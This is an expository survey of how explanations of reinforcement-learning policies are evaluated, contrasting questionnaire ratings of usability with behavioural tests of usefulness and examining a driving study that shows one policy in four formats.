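# Usability and Usefulness of Explanations in Sequential Decision-Making Systems

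## Explaining a policy, and two ways to judge the explanation

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that many of its early advances concerned systems that make one isolated decision, such as a neural network that sorts inputs into categories. A sequential decision-making system acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Examples include self-driving cars and programs that advise on a patient's drug doses as the illness develops. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, and a policy explanation is an account of that rule for a human reader.

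One can judge the explanation by asking people whether they find it easy, pleasant and worth using, or by testing whether it helps them do something, such as predict the system's next move. An explanation that does well on one measure does not always do well on the other.

### A small policy

Many sequential systems acquire their policies through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, with rewards as the guide. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the loop. At each step the agent is in a state, which is a set of features describing the situation. It chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its aim is to collect as much total reward as possible over the whole run. A policy, written π, maps states to actions, so π(s) = a means that in state s the agent takes action a. (Some policies give each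 action a probability instead.)

The policy below is an invented example. A car drives on a three-lane highway, and three yes/no features make up its state. Suppose that training rewarded it for every second at its target speed and penalised it heavily for a crash, and that it ended up with this rule:

```
Is there a car close ahead in this lane?
├─ No  → keep lane and speed
└─ Yes → Is the left lane free?
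         ├─ Yes → move left
         └─ No  → Is the right lane free?
                  ├─ Yes → move right
                  └─ No  → slow down
```

This drawing is a decision tree. A reader starts at the top and follows the answers down to an action. With a car close ahead, traffic on the left and a gap on the right, the answers are yes, no, yes, and the action is to move right. Three yes/no features make eight possible states, and the tree assigns an action to each. A large neural network can also assign an action to every state, but nobody can tell which action it will choose by reading the network.

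### Why sequences are harder to explain

Even this car could puzzle its passengers. Suppose it moves left to pass a slow driver, and ten seconds later it is stuck behind a lorry with traffic on its right, and brakes hard. Braking was correct in that state, but the trouble began with the lane change, which looked fine at the time. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, point out that sequential systems often lack clear and immediate signs of a wrong action, so the consequences are visible only in hindsight. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

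Methods made for single decisions only partly help explain a policy. Feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, might correctly show that "car close ahead" led to the lane change. Baier and colleagues object that such a score leaves out how the action serves the agent's long-term objective and how the agent expects to handle what follows.

Mistakes can also affect later decisions. When a program sorts photographs, a wrong answer doesn't change the next photograph. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) explains that in reinforcement learning, the policy determines which states the agent encounters, so a bad action both lowers the immediate reward and leads the agent into different situations. If the car brakes when it should have moved right, the gap on the right may close, and every later decision then starts from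 a situation the car could have avoided.

A person watching the car builds a mental model of how it works and has to keep revising it. Someone who sees the car pass on the left twice may conclude that it always does, then have to correct that model when the left lane is full and the car goes right. According to Tambwekar and Gombolay, an explanation should close the gap between the user's mental model and the actual policy, even as the mental model keeps changing. This is harder for people who train or supervise an agent, because their feedback changes its behaviour and they must then adjust their feedback to the new behaviour. Baier and colleagues add that everyday users readily ascribe agency to systems that act over time, so their mental models may initially include motives that the policy does not have.

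### Whole policies, single actions and approximations

A global explanation covers the whole policy, and a local explanation covers one action in one situation. The tree above is global, while "The car moved right because a car was close ahead, the left lane was full and the right lane was free" is local. It explains a sudden swerve to a passenger but doesn't cover the other seven states. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people who need a particular decision justified may want a local explanation, while those looking for bias or scientific understanding may want a global one. Predicting what an agent will do in situations one hasn't seen also requires a global explanation, or enough local ones to work out the rule. Besides trees, global explanations can take the form of programs that express the policy or video clips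 of the agent at important moments.

It also matters whether the explanation is the policy itself or a substitute for it. Saulières separates policies whose form makes them readable from surrogate models, which are readable models that imitate an opaque policy. Of the 88 works the survey lists under interpretable policies, 54 belong to the first group and 34 to the second, and half of the surrogates are decision trees.

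Suppose the invented car ran on a neural network that behaved exactly like the three-test tree, and an engineer fitted a surrogate with only two tests. If a car is close ahead, the surrogate moves left when the left lane is free and otherwise slows down. It agrees with the network in seven of the eight states. In the eighth, a car is close ahead, the left lane is full and the right lane is free, so the network moves right but the surrogate slows down. That state hardly ever occurs on an empty road, but it might occur every minute on a road where the left lane is always crowded. Tambwekar and Gombolay consider this kind of mismatch a critical flaw in trees fitted to a finished policy, since the reader may be studying "merely an understandable approximation". *STACHE* (2025), which proposes an exact local method, also criticizes surrogate trees and programs for their "fidelity gaps".

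Small disagreements can also grow over a sequence of steps. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation* restates a known bound on imitation. If an imitator picks the wrong action in at most a share ε of the states that the original visits, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the original's by up to T²ε, assuming the penalty for a single step is at most 1. T is squared because the imitator has T chances to make its first error, each with probability of about ε, and after that error it may spend nearly T steps in states the original never visits, where nothing limits its mistakes. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, T²ε is 25. If errors stayed isolated, the figure would be Tε, or 0.5. This is a worst case, and it applies to an imitator that acts on its own choices, not to a tree that someone only reads. Still, a person who uses the tree to predict the next ten moves is in much the same position,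 because after the first wrong guess the sequence they imagine differs from the real one.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a mild example of this. The original controller pushes a cart smoothly back and forth to keep a pole upright. A surrogate tree closely matched those pushes on the same recorded states. When the tree controlled the cart by itself, it also kept the pole up, but its force switched direction rapidly. Someone who had studied only the tree would have understood roughly which way the controller pushes but had the wrong idea of how it moves the cart.

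One solution is to train a decision tree as the policy. Reinforcement learning can do this with a differentiable decision tree because its branches are soft and adjustable. The researcher then converts the branches into yes/no tests. As long as the agent acts by the converted tree, the explanation and the policy are the same tree.

### Usability: will anyone want it?

Usability is how easy, pleasant and worth using people judge an explanation to be, and it is usually measured with a questionnaire. The main tradition of such questionnaires goes back to Davis (1985), *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis about office software. Davis was reacting against tests that measured only objective performance. Office workers were mostly free to choose whether to use a new system, and it could not help them if they didn't use it. Davis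 therefore set out to measure their motivation to use a system, and hypothesized that people form this motivation quickly. If so, a short demonstration and some questions could forecast adoption long before the system was finished. Davis states that the thesis does not examine the relation between use and performance.

Four years later, Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, published the two scales that made the model famous. A Newcastle University summary, *technology acceptance model*, defines perceived usefulness as a person's perception of how far using a technology improves performance, and perceived ease of use as the degree to which a person believes that using it is free of effort. Davis tested the scales on 152 users and four application programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with current use in one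 study and at 0.85 with expected future use in the other, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for ease of use. These correlations are strong, but users reported or predicted their own use. The results therefore support the scales as forecasts of what people say they will adopt, but don't show that anyone worked better.

Adoption matters because even an explanation that contains everything a person needs cannot help if the person will not read it. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants, given a written account of a self-driving car's policy, ignored the text, preferring to go by first impressions from a video. Another, who received the policy as program code, called it "functionally useless".

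### Usefulness: what can people do with it?

Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what people can do, and their behaviour is the evidence for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the most common test for policy explanations, forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, whether or not the model is right. For the invented car, the test might describe a car close ahead, a full left lane and a free right lane. "Move right" matches the car's policy, so it counts as correct even from someone who thinks braking would be wiser. Simulatability is how well people can make these predictions.

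The same list of proposed experiments includes one in which people see two explanations and choose the better one. This preference test belongs with usability, although Doshi-Velez and Kim place it beside forward simulation as a measure of explanation quality.

Prediction is one of several abilities that count. A safety driver needs to notice when the car is about to do something wrong, and an engineer needs to find the faulty branch. Failing to test whether an explanation supports these abilities risks false security. Suppose the car's maker supplied the sentence "The car always chooses the safest available move." It is short and reassuring, but nobody can use it to tell whether the car will go left, go right or brake. A passenger who felt informed by it might well stop watching the road. Tambwekar and Gombolay warn that a wrong understanding of an agent encourages this kind of blind compliance.

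### Perceived usefulness is a rating

Despite its name, "perceived usefulness" counts as evidence of usability, because it is a questionnaire score that records people's opinions about their performance. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's version, adapted from a survey on electronic services, people rate statements such as "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance". Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers in the field often declare an explanation successful based on such ratings without testing whether it serves its purpose.

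Ratings sometimes miss a real benefit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations and with none. The actionable explanations significantly improved performance, but survey answers did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A possible reason, noted in the paper, is that participants did not care enough about the task to want explanations. Even so, the survey alone would have missed the benefit. Ratings can also overstate a benefit. In *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), a study of highlighting that warns of possible AI fabrications, people tended to rank richer displays as more useful. However, the estimated gain in quiz accuracy was largest with multi-coloured highlighting, and adding a written explanation did not increase it. This comparison uses group averages,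 so it does not establish that the people who liked the explanation most were the ones it failed to help.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) argues that nobody should rely on ratings without objective measures, but its participants had no relevant expertise, and it cites evidence that experts' ratings are more informative. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe for patients on a screen, in some cases with dose suggestions from a reinforcement-learning system. Suggestions alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and suggestions with an explanation by 85. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. The study measured influence, not benefit, because there was no agreed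 correct dose. Still, it gives little support to the idea that experts know what influences them.

Ratings still have some value. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which subjective and objective measures of usability correlated positively overall, though they could lead to contradictory conclusions. The paper recommends measuring both, partly because people may not trust a system they wrongly perceive as unpredictable.

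### Faithfulness is a separate matter

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produces the agent's actions. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on natural language processing, distinguishes the two and argues that confusing them is dangerous. It adds that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

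A faithful explanation can be useful in one way and harmful in another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) offers evidence from experiments with 3,800 participants, though on single predictions rather than sequences. Some participants saw the model's inner workings, a perfectly faithful explanation, while others saw the same model as a black box. Those who saw a transparent model with few features could simulate it better, but they were no better at following it when doing so would have helped. Transparency also made people worse at spotting and correcting the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

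Faithfulness does not guarantee usability either, as the participant who dismissed the program code shows. An unfaithful explanation can still be of some use. The two-test surrogate is wrong about the invented car, but a hurried reader might predict more of the car's moves from two tests than from an exact tree with five hundred. That reader cannot know, however, when the surrogate will fail. Tambwekar and Gombolay held faithfulness constant by deriving all the explanations in their driving study from a single tree, so the format accounts for differences in what people liked and what they could predict.

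## How usability and usefulness are measured

### Questionnaires

A usability questionnaire lists statements, and people mark how strongly they agree with each one, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. One of the statements in *Beyond Satisfaction* is "I enjoyed the AI agent". Researchers average the answers to related statements into a score.

Acceptance surveys are based on Davis's two scales and treat the agent as something a person might adopt. Besides perceived usefulness and ease of use, the survey that Tambwekar and Gombolay adapted covers attitude (whether using the agent seems a good idea), trust (whether the person would rely on it) and intention to use (whether they expect to use it if they can). A person can rate an agent high on some of these measures and low on others. For example, a passenger might find the invented car's decision tree easy to read and trust the car, yet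 not intend to look at the tree again.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, presents the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which people use to rate the explanation itself. They rate whether it is satisfying, whether it is detailed and complete enough, and whether it helps them understand the system and judge when to trust it. Hoffman's group checked nine candidate questions with a content validity ratio, which reflects how many judges consider a question essential to measuring satisfaction. A high ratio suggests that the questions are about satisfaction, but it is not evidence that satisfied people understand the system.

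Researchers also check whether people answer the questions in a scale consistently. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) takes questions on explanation quality and on trust from Hoffman's group, and reports a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.8 for every score built from several questions. If a scale has k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Three questions that correlate at 0.6 therefore give 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82. A high alpha establishes only that the questions measure the same thing, which could be how friendly an explanation sounds rather than how clear it is.

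Ratings can show how people felt about an explanation, which of two formats they prefer, and whether they expect to use it. But ratings are noisy even as measures of feeling. Winikoff measured trust twice, with a single question after each scenario and a longer set of questions after every third scenario. Of the 131 people who passed the attention checks, Winikoff excluded 27 (about one in five) because their answers on the two measures differed by at least 2 points out of 10.

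Ratings also reflect factors unrelated to the explanation. In the same study, men's median trust in a search-and-rescue drone was half a point higher than women's on a five-point scale, the same as the gap between the two kinds of explanation being compared. Gyevnar and Towers warn that ratings can be sensitive to who answers and how the question is worded, and they complain that people often borrow Hoffman's recommendations without a grounding in survey design. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats users' confidence as a measure of how persuasive an explanation is, which makes confidence evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

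### Behavioural tests

Gyevnar and Towers aim to collect measures that depend on what people do. They want explanations to have "actionability", which they define as the ability to affect or change human behaviour. Taken literally, this definition includes explanations that change behaviour for the worse, so most of their tests also need an answer key or a score. Their running example is a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

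In the most common test, forward simulation, participants predict the agent's next action. They pick the action from a list or perform it in an interactive version of the environment, and succeed if it matches the policy. Researchers can also have participants predict the next several actions or identify the action the agent considers worst. Forward simulation is easy to score and works in almost any setting, though the list becomes unwieldy when an agent has hundreds of possible actions.

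Participants can also score well by guessing. The invented car has four actions, so random guessing scores 25%. However, the car keeps its lane and speed in all four states with no car close ahead, so a participant who always gives that answer scores 50% on a test that uses each of the eight states once. If the questions come from a real drive in which a car is close ahead only a tenth of the time, the same participant scores 90% without reading the explanation. A reported accuracy means little unless the reader knows which situations the researchers chose and what a constant answer would have scored.

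Many explanations also contain the answer to a next-action test. "I am moving right because the left lane is full" is a good explanation for a passenger, but a test participant can read the action in it instead of predicting it. Researchers must either leave such explanations out or remove the part that reveals the action. Even a fair next-action test covers very little of what a long-running agent does. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who can predict each of them might still not know what they are for.

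In goal prediction, researchers train several agents in the same world, each with a different reward function, and write a plain description of each goal. The participant sees an explanation of one agent's behaviour and picks its goal from the list. The correct answer is the goal that matches the reward function used to train that agent. One drawback is that someone has to design the reward functions and train an agent for each. The explanation also can't state the goal outright, because the participant would then have nothing to infer.

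A goal test can mislead when the goals differ in some superficial way. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used four goals, only one of which had negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign in the explanation. They also noticed that the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly, so a participant who reads an agent's behaviour correctly may still choose the wrong goal.

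A sub-goal falls between these extremes. It is what the agent is trying to do over the next handful of actions, such as crossing the nearest bridge. This is probably closest to what a developer wants to know when something goes wrong, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers may have to label situations by hand and score participants on whether they agree with those labels. If the researcher and the participant both see the same purpose in behaviour that has none, the participant's answer is scored as correct.

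In a counterfactual test, the participant looks for a change to the situation that would alter the agent's action. They might choose from a list of changes or edit the scene themselves. Researchers can check the answer by running the policy on the altered situation, although finding the smallest such change may take a lot of computation.

The exact wording of the question affects whether a participant can get it wrong. In the invented car example, there is a car close ahead, the left lane is full and the right lane is free, so the car moves right. Clearing the road ahead would make it keep its lane, clearing the left lane would make it go left, and filling the right lane would make it slow down. Changing any one of these three conditions alters the action, so a participant asked for "a change that would make the car do something else" can't get it wrong. If asked for the change that would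 make the car slow down, the participant has one right answer out of three. Counterfactual explanations are also hard to test this way, because they often state the change that the participant is supposed to find.

The remaining tests have people and agents work together. The simplest test measures the team's score, such as how many chess puzzles people solve with an agent that offers explanations. This is close to what an employer would care about. But a team can do well without explanations if either the agent or the person plays well, so the score is informative only when compared with that of a similar team that had no explanations.

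Researchers can also count conflicts between teammates, such as blocking each other's way, attempting the same job or failing to communicate accurately, and treat a lower count as success. Gyevnar and Towers consider conflicts hard to measure, and a low count can also result from poor coordination. In their grid world, a soldier and a farmer who don't coordinate might stay side by side. The farmer would be safe and the two would have no conflicts, but the fields would go untended. It seems wise to report conflicts together with the amount of work done.

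Finally, researchers can time people during any of these tests. Less time suggests a lighter mental load, and a team that finishes sooner with the same result has done better. But times are very noisy, and quick answers may be guesses, so a faster answer is an improvement only if accuracy doesn't drop. Towers and colleagues timed 1,600 answers in a study of four explanation methods. When the explanation was a sentence naming the agent's next action, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, perhaps because people had to imagine what the action was for. The researchers detected no difference with the other three methods.

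Some studies also record participants' confidence, and Tambwekar and Gombolay weight each prediction by it in their driving experiment. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether people learned from the explanation, guessed well or already knew the answer. In some cases, the comparison can be a bare description of the agent's next action. An explanation that does no better than this description has added nothing about the agent's reasons.

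### An experiment with empty explanations

A stricter comparison uses explanations that look like real ones but have no content. The idea comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found in 1978 that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. *Beyond Satisfaction* calls such explanations placebic and compares them with actionable ones, which add information that could improve understanding.

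Participants chose the age at which a person or married couple should file for Social Security, the American state pension, to collect the most money over their lifetimes. They saw marital status, current age, expected lifespan and the size of the basic benefit. For someone whose best filing age is 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation gave a reason that the reader could also apply to the next case: the person has a long lifespan and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments.

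The researchers recruited 189 people online and divided them into three groups of 63, which received no explanations, placebic explanations or actionable explanations. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each answer. The two explanation groups also saw a message from the agent. Participants then made 18 choices across ten test scenarios without help, with bonus pay for accuracy.

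| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller test errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Its advantage over people with no explanation was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.073). According to the paper's abstract, actionable explanations beat both of the other groups on objective measures, which holds for bonus pay but not for error. The two measures differ because the bonus for a choice fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so larger errors did not reduce it further. On both measures, the placebic group's results were statistically equivalent to those of people who had no explanation.

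The groups given the two kinds of explanation reported equivalent satisfaction with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. On a second score, for how much the explanations had helped, the researchers could establish neither a difference nor an equivalence between the groups.

The relation between ratings and individual performance is more mixed than the title suggests. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with test error (r = −0.07), but people tended to make smaller errors if they felt that the practice section had prepared them well (r = −0.39) or rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32). These two correlations are modest, accounting for about 15% and 10% of the variation in error. They are also hard to interpret because participants filled in the survey after the test, in which they had seen their error on every choice. Those who had done well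 had an obvious reason to agree that "The practice section prepared me well for the test section," so the ratings may be more a result of performance than a predictor of it.

This experiment tested learning from an expert, which is different from predicting a policy. Answers were scored against the best filing age according to a benefits calculator, so a participant who already understood Social Security could have scored perfectly while ignoring the agent. A prediction test scores answers against what the agent does, including its mistakes. The two tests have the same correct answers only when the agent is always right, and people often want explanations because it might not be. The experiment also involved no sequence of actions, since one filing decision did not affect the next scenario. The result is good evidence that satisfaction can fail to detect an empty explanation, but weaker evidence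 about how well satisfaction tracks people's ability to predict what a sequential agent will do.

### What researchers measure in practice

Most papers in the field involve no participants. Towers and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Milani and colleagues that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, and those studies used a wide variety of methods. According to Gyevnar and Towers, researchers overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity (how closely an explanation matches the agent's outputs) and performance (how well an interpretable policy does its task), both of which a computer can calculate.

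Four recent papers show how much the evidence varies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared trees, linear formulas and small neural networks that imitate larger networks. Winikoff studied BDI agents, which choose actions by reasoning about beliefs, desires and intentions, and tested contrastive explanations, which answer "why did you do this instead of that?" *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) drew graphs of cause and effect for an agent that plays a war game. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) turned game-playing networks into simpler models, including decision trees.

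| Study | People | Behavioural test | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Winikoff | 161 responses, 104 analysed | None | Trust, explanation quality, level of detail, perceived understanding, belief that the system acted correctly, preference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 experts | Multiple-choice questions about what would happen next | Explanation quality and trust |
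| Qian and colleagues | 50 | Working out a tree's action, four times | Trust |

Kohler and colleagues avoided user studies because of their cost. They rewrote each policy as a plain program whose operations run one after another. They used the program's running time to approximate the effort of working out one action, and its size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading the whole policy. This let them train and measure about 40,000 policies, too many for any user study. Their results partly matched earlier findings with people. Trees came out as easier to interpret than neural networks when measured by running time, but a network could score better than a tree when measured by size.

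However, running time seems an unreliable measure of human effort. One of the paper's example policies, for driving a car up a hill, computes three weighted sums, with coefficients such as −30.830, and takes the action with the largest sum. A processor does this almost instantly, but hardly anyone could do it in their head. Running time may be reasonable for comparing two trees, but it is less convincing for comparing a tree with a formula.

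Winikoff had the largest sample and measured "effectiveness" by trust, perceived understanding and people's belief that the system had acted correctly, all of which are evidence of usability under the definitions used here. Contrastive explanations earned more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 and 3.0 for a pancake-making robot, but people preferred them in only two of the six scenarios and preferred full explanations in two others. In two scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who received none.

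It is hard to know whether that last result is bad news. Winikoff counts higher trust as a success because the systems in the scenarios were trustworthy. But a study in which the systems never behave wrongly can't distinguish people who trust a system for good reasons from people who would trust it anyway. Adding a few scenarios in which the robot does the wrong thing would have turned the question about correctness into a behavioural test.

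Zhang and colleagues tested eight participants who averaged more than 1,000 hours of playing strategy games. Each participant answered different questions under two conditions. In one they could see the causal graph for the current moment, and in the other they could look back through earlier moments and see scores for the importance of each feature. They got 8 out of 8 right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it. If each participant answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, then four did better with the graph and none did worse. Chance alone would put four such differences in the same direction one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

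The questions may also have favoured the graph. One question was which type of allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The graph has arrows between types of unit, so a participant may only have had to find the right arrow. This is a less obvious case of the problem of explanations that contain the answer. The paper reports another "behavior prediction" result, of 86% to 91% accuracy across four games, but it measures how well the causal model predicted the agent's actions, with no people involved.

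Participants in *ReShap* received a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man and the values of some features, and had to infer the tree's action. Qian and colleagues credit this protocol to Kohler and colleagues, whose paper had no participants. The test had 50 participants, more than the behavioural test in *CausalXRL*, but it had only four questions and no comparison group, and the paper gives the results only in charts. The features are neural network outputs that have names like F13 and no known meaning, so a participant could follow the branches correctly by comparing numbers without learning anything about how the agent plays.

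According to the appendix, the questions are based on the printed tree. But the appendix lists values for features 2, 4 and 12, and the tree's first test is on feature 13, so participants may have seen a different tree. The paper calls its other exercise "trust calibration", but a trust rating can't show calibration unless someone compares it with how often the agent deserves trust.

*ReShap* shows that a model can have high fidelity, choosing the same action as an agent in most states, and still earn a very different score. On a simulated moon landing, a tree chose the same action as one of the original networks in 78% of states, and a logistic regression model (a set of weighted sums converted into probabilities) did so in 73%. Yet the tree earned only 46% of the network's score, while the regression model earned 198%.

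Two of the four papers tested what people could do, one with eight participants and the other with a single tree. Often, no one has tested whether a new kind of explanation is useful.

### Why keep the questionnaires

Ratings are still useful alongside behavioural tests. Gyevnar and Towers, who argue for behavioural tests, also recommend asking people about their confidence and understanding, partly because the answers are relevant to whether people will adopt the explanation. A prediction test can't show this because its participants have agreed to study whatever the researcher gives them.

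Ratings also help to reveal misplaced confidence. People who know they predict badly will probably be careful, but those who predict badly and feel sure of themselves may be worse off than people who had no explanation. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these two groups, so researchers need to ask people how confident they are.

Prediction scores also don't measure how much effort an explanation takes to understand. Two formats might both lead to 90% accuracy, even if people understand one at a glance and the other only after exhausting concentration. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the review of 74 papers, describes cognitive load as hard to measure but invaluable to assess. It notes that some forms of policy take a lot of initial effort to understand, and suit situations where the long-term benefit justifies that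 effort. Timing people captures some of this effort, but it can't distinguish someone who is struggling from someone who is interested.

People's comments and ratings can also reveal problems that a designer could act on but that a score doesn't show. In *CausalXRL*, every answer given with the graph was correct, a score of 8 out of 8. But one expert was confused by a pair of arrows showing that two types of unit each reduced the other, and understood them as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained them. The experts' lowest rating of the graphs for single moments, 4.00 out of 5, was for the statement about being able to anticipate the agent's next moves.

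## The driving experiment: one policy shown in four formats

Few studies of policy explanations measure both what people think of an explanation and how well they can use it. Tambwekar and Gombolay measured both in an experiment with 231 people recruited online and a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each participant saw the same driving policy explained as a decision tree, a plain paragraph, a simplified text or a program. Participants given the tree predicted the car's behaviour better than those given either text, but those given the simplified text gave higher usefulness ratings. The researchers call this a preference–performance trade-off.

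Four documents describe the experiment. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) included it in a version of *Interpretable Policy Specification and Synthesis through Natural Language and RL*, a preprint about programming simulated vehicles in plain English. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) reported it in a separate paper, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*. The journal article followed in 2024, and Tambwekar (2024) also described the study in a doctoral dissertation, *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions*. All four report the same 231 participants and the same main estimates, so they count as one piece of evidence. The earlier versions include some details that the article omits.

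### A policy that a person wrote

The car's policy came from a dataset of 200 highway policies that ordinary people had specified for *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021). Online workers looked at pictures of the highway and filled in a decision tree of 15 boxes by dragging questions and actions from a list. They then described their tree in their own words. The researchers kept an entry only if the description covered most of the tree's decisions, which ruled out answers such as "Trees are great, I liked working with trees."

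For the experiment, Tambwekar and Gombolay chose a complete tree of depth three, the largest the dataset allowed. It has seven questions and eight endings, each of which is an action. A reader answers three questions to reach any ending.

A person had specified the tree, so every format could describe exactly what the car does. No participant had to use an approximate explanation of a deep neural network. The experiment therefore tests which format people read best when the tree is accurate, but not whether researchers can extract such a tree from a large network or how an inaccurate tree affects readers.

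### How reinforcement learning can produce a readable tree

The tree in the study stands in for the kind that reinforcement learning can produce with a differentiable decision tree. Training usually works by making small changes to a policy's numbers and keeping to the direction that raises the reward. This works badly on an ordinary tree. A small change to a threshold usually has no effect at all, and then at some point it suddenly changes the action. A differentiable decision tree therefore replaces each yes/no test with a soft one:

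D = σ(α(w · x − c))

Here x is the list of numbers describing the state, w is a list of weights, c is a threshold, and α controls how sharp the test is. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The result, D, is the share of the tree's decision that goes down the "yes" branch.

The 2021 preprint that included the experiment works through a small example in an appendix. The state is (0.1, 0.4, 2, −0.3) and α is 1. The first test compares the third number with a threshold of 3, so D = σ(2 − 3), or about 0.27. The "yes" branch gets 27% of the decision and the "no" branch gets 73%. The next test gives 0.52 on the "yes" side and 0.33 on the "no" side. Multiplying the shares along each path gives 0.14, 0.13, 0.24 and 0.49 for the four endings. The second and fourth endings recommend the first action, so it gets a probability of about 0.62, and the other action gets 0.38. A small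 change in a weight changes these figures slightly, so training can improve the tree in small steps.

After training, the researcher converts the soft tree into an ordinary one. The researcher makes α extremely large, so that each test gives a plain yes or no, and keeps only the most heavily weighted feature in each test and the most probable action at each ending. In the example, the third number is not above 3 and the first number is not above 1, so the converted tree takes the first action, which the soft tree also favoured.

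The two trees will sometimes give different results. One soft test in the example adds 0.6 times the second number to 0.5 times the fourth and checks whether the total is above 0. The converted test uses only the second number. If the second number is 0.4 and the fourth is −0.6, the soft test leans towards "no" (0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06), while the converted test gives "yes". Tambwekar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the conversion did not make policies perform worse.

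### What the participants did

The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The study took 18 minutes on average and paid $4. The four formats and two opening videos made eight groups. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about 58 people saw each format, and about 29 saw each combination of format and video.

The plain paragraph, or basic text, came from a template that turns a tree into sentences. For the simplified text, the researchers reworded the paragraph in easier language and added indentation. The program was a set of if–else statements. Each participant saw only one format.

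Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car driving. In one version the car reached a finish line, and in the other it crashed into another car, although it followed the same policy in both. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip they chose what the car would do next from five options, one of which was "none of the above", and rated their confidence. The other options were short sequences of actions, such as "move right and speed up" or "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead", so participants could not safely assume that the car would drive sensibly.

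Next, participants received an explanation and answered the same four questions again. They finished with the acceptance survey described earlier, which gives five ratings. Its 16 statements refer to "this explainable agent", so people were rating the car and the explanation together. But the car's policy was the same for everyone, so differences in ratings between formats should still come from the formats.

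The researchers removed repeat submissions. According to the 2021 appendix, they also removed people who gave vague written answers or the same rating to every statement in a block.

### A score that combines accuracy and confidence

Tambwekar and Gombolay's main measure of prediction takes account of how sure people were. Each answer counts as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The researchers multiply this by the person's confidence, which runs from 0.2 ("not confident") to 1.0 ("extremely confident") in steps of 0.2. They add up the four results from after the explanation and subtract the same sum from before it:

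score = Σ (confidence × ±1) after − Σ (confidence × ±1) before

Each sum can lie between −4 and +4, so the score can lie between −8 and +8.

Someone who first answers two questions right and two wrong, all at the same confidence, has a starting sum of 0. If the explanation leads them to three right answers at 0.8 and one wrong answer at 0.4, the new sum is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, so their score is +2.0. If they instead end up with two right answers at 0.6 and two wrong answers at 1.0, the new sum is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, so their score is −0.8. The second score is negative, even though the number of right answers hasn't changed, because the explanation has left the person more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

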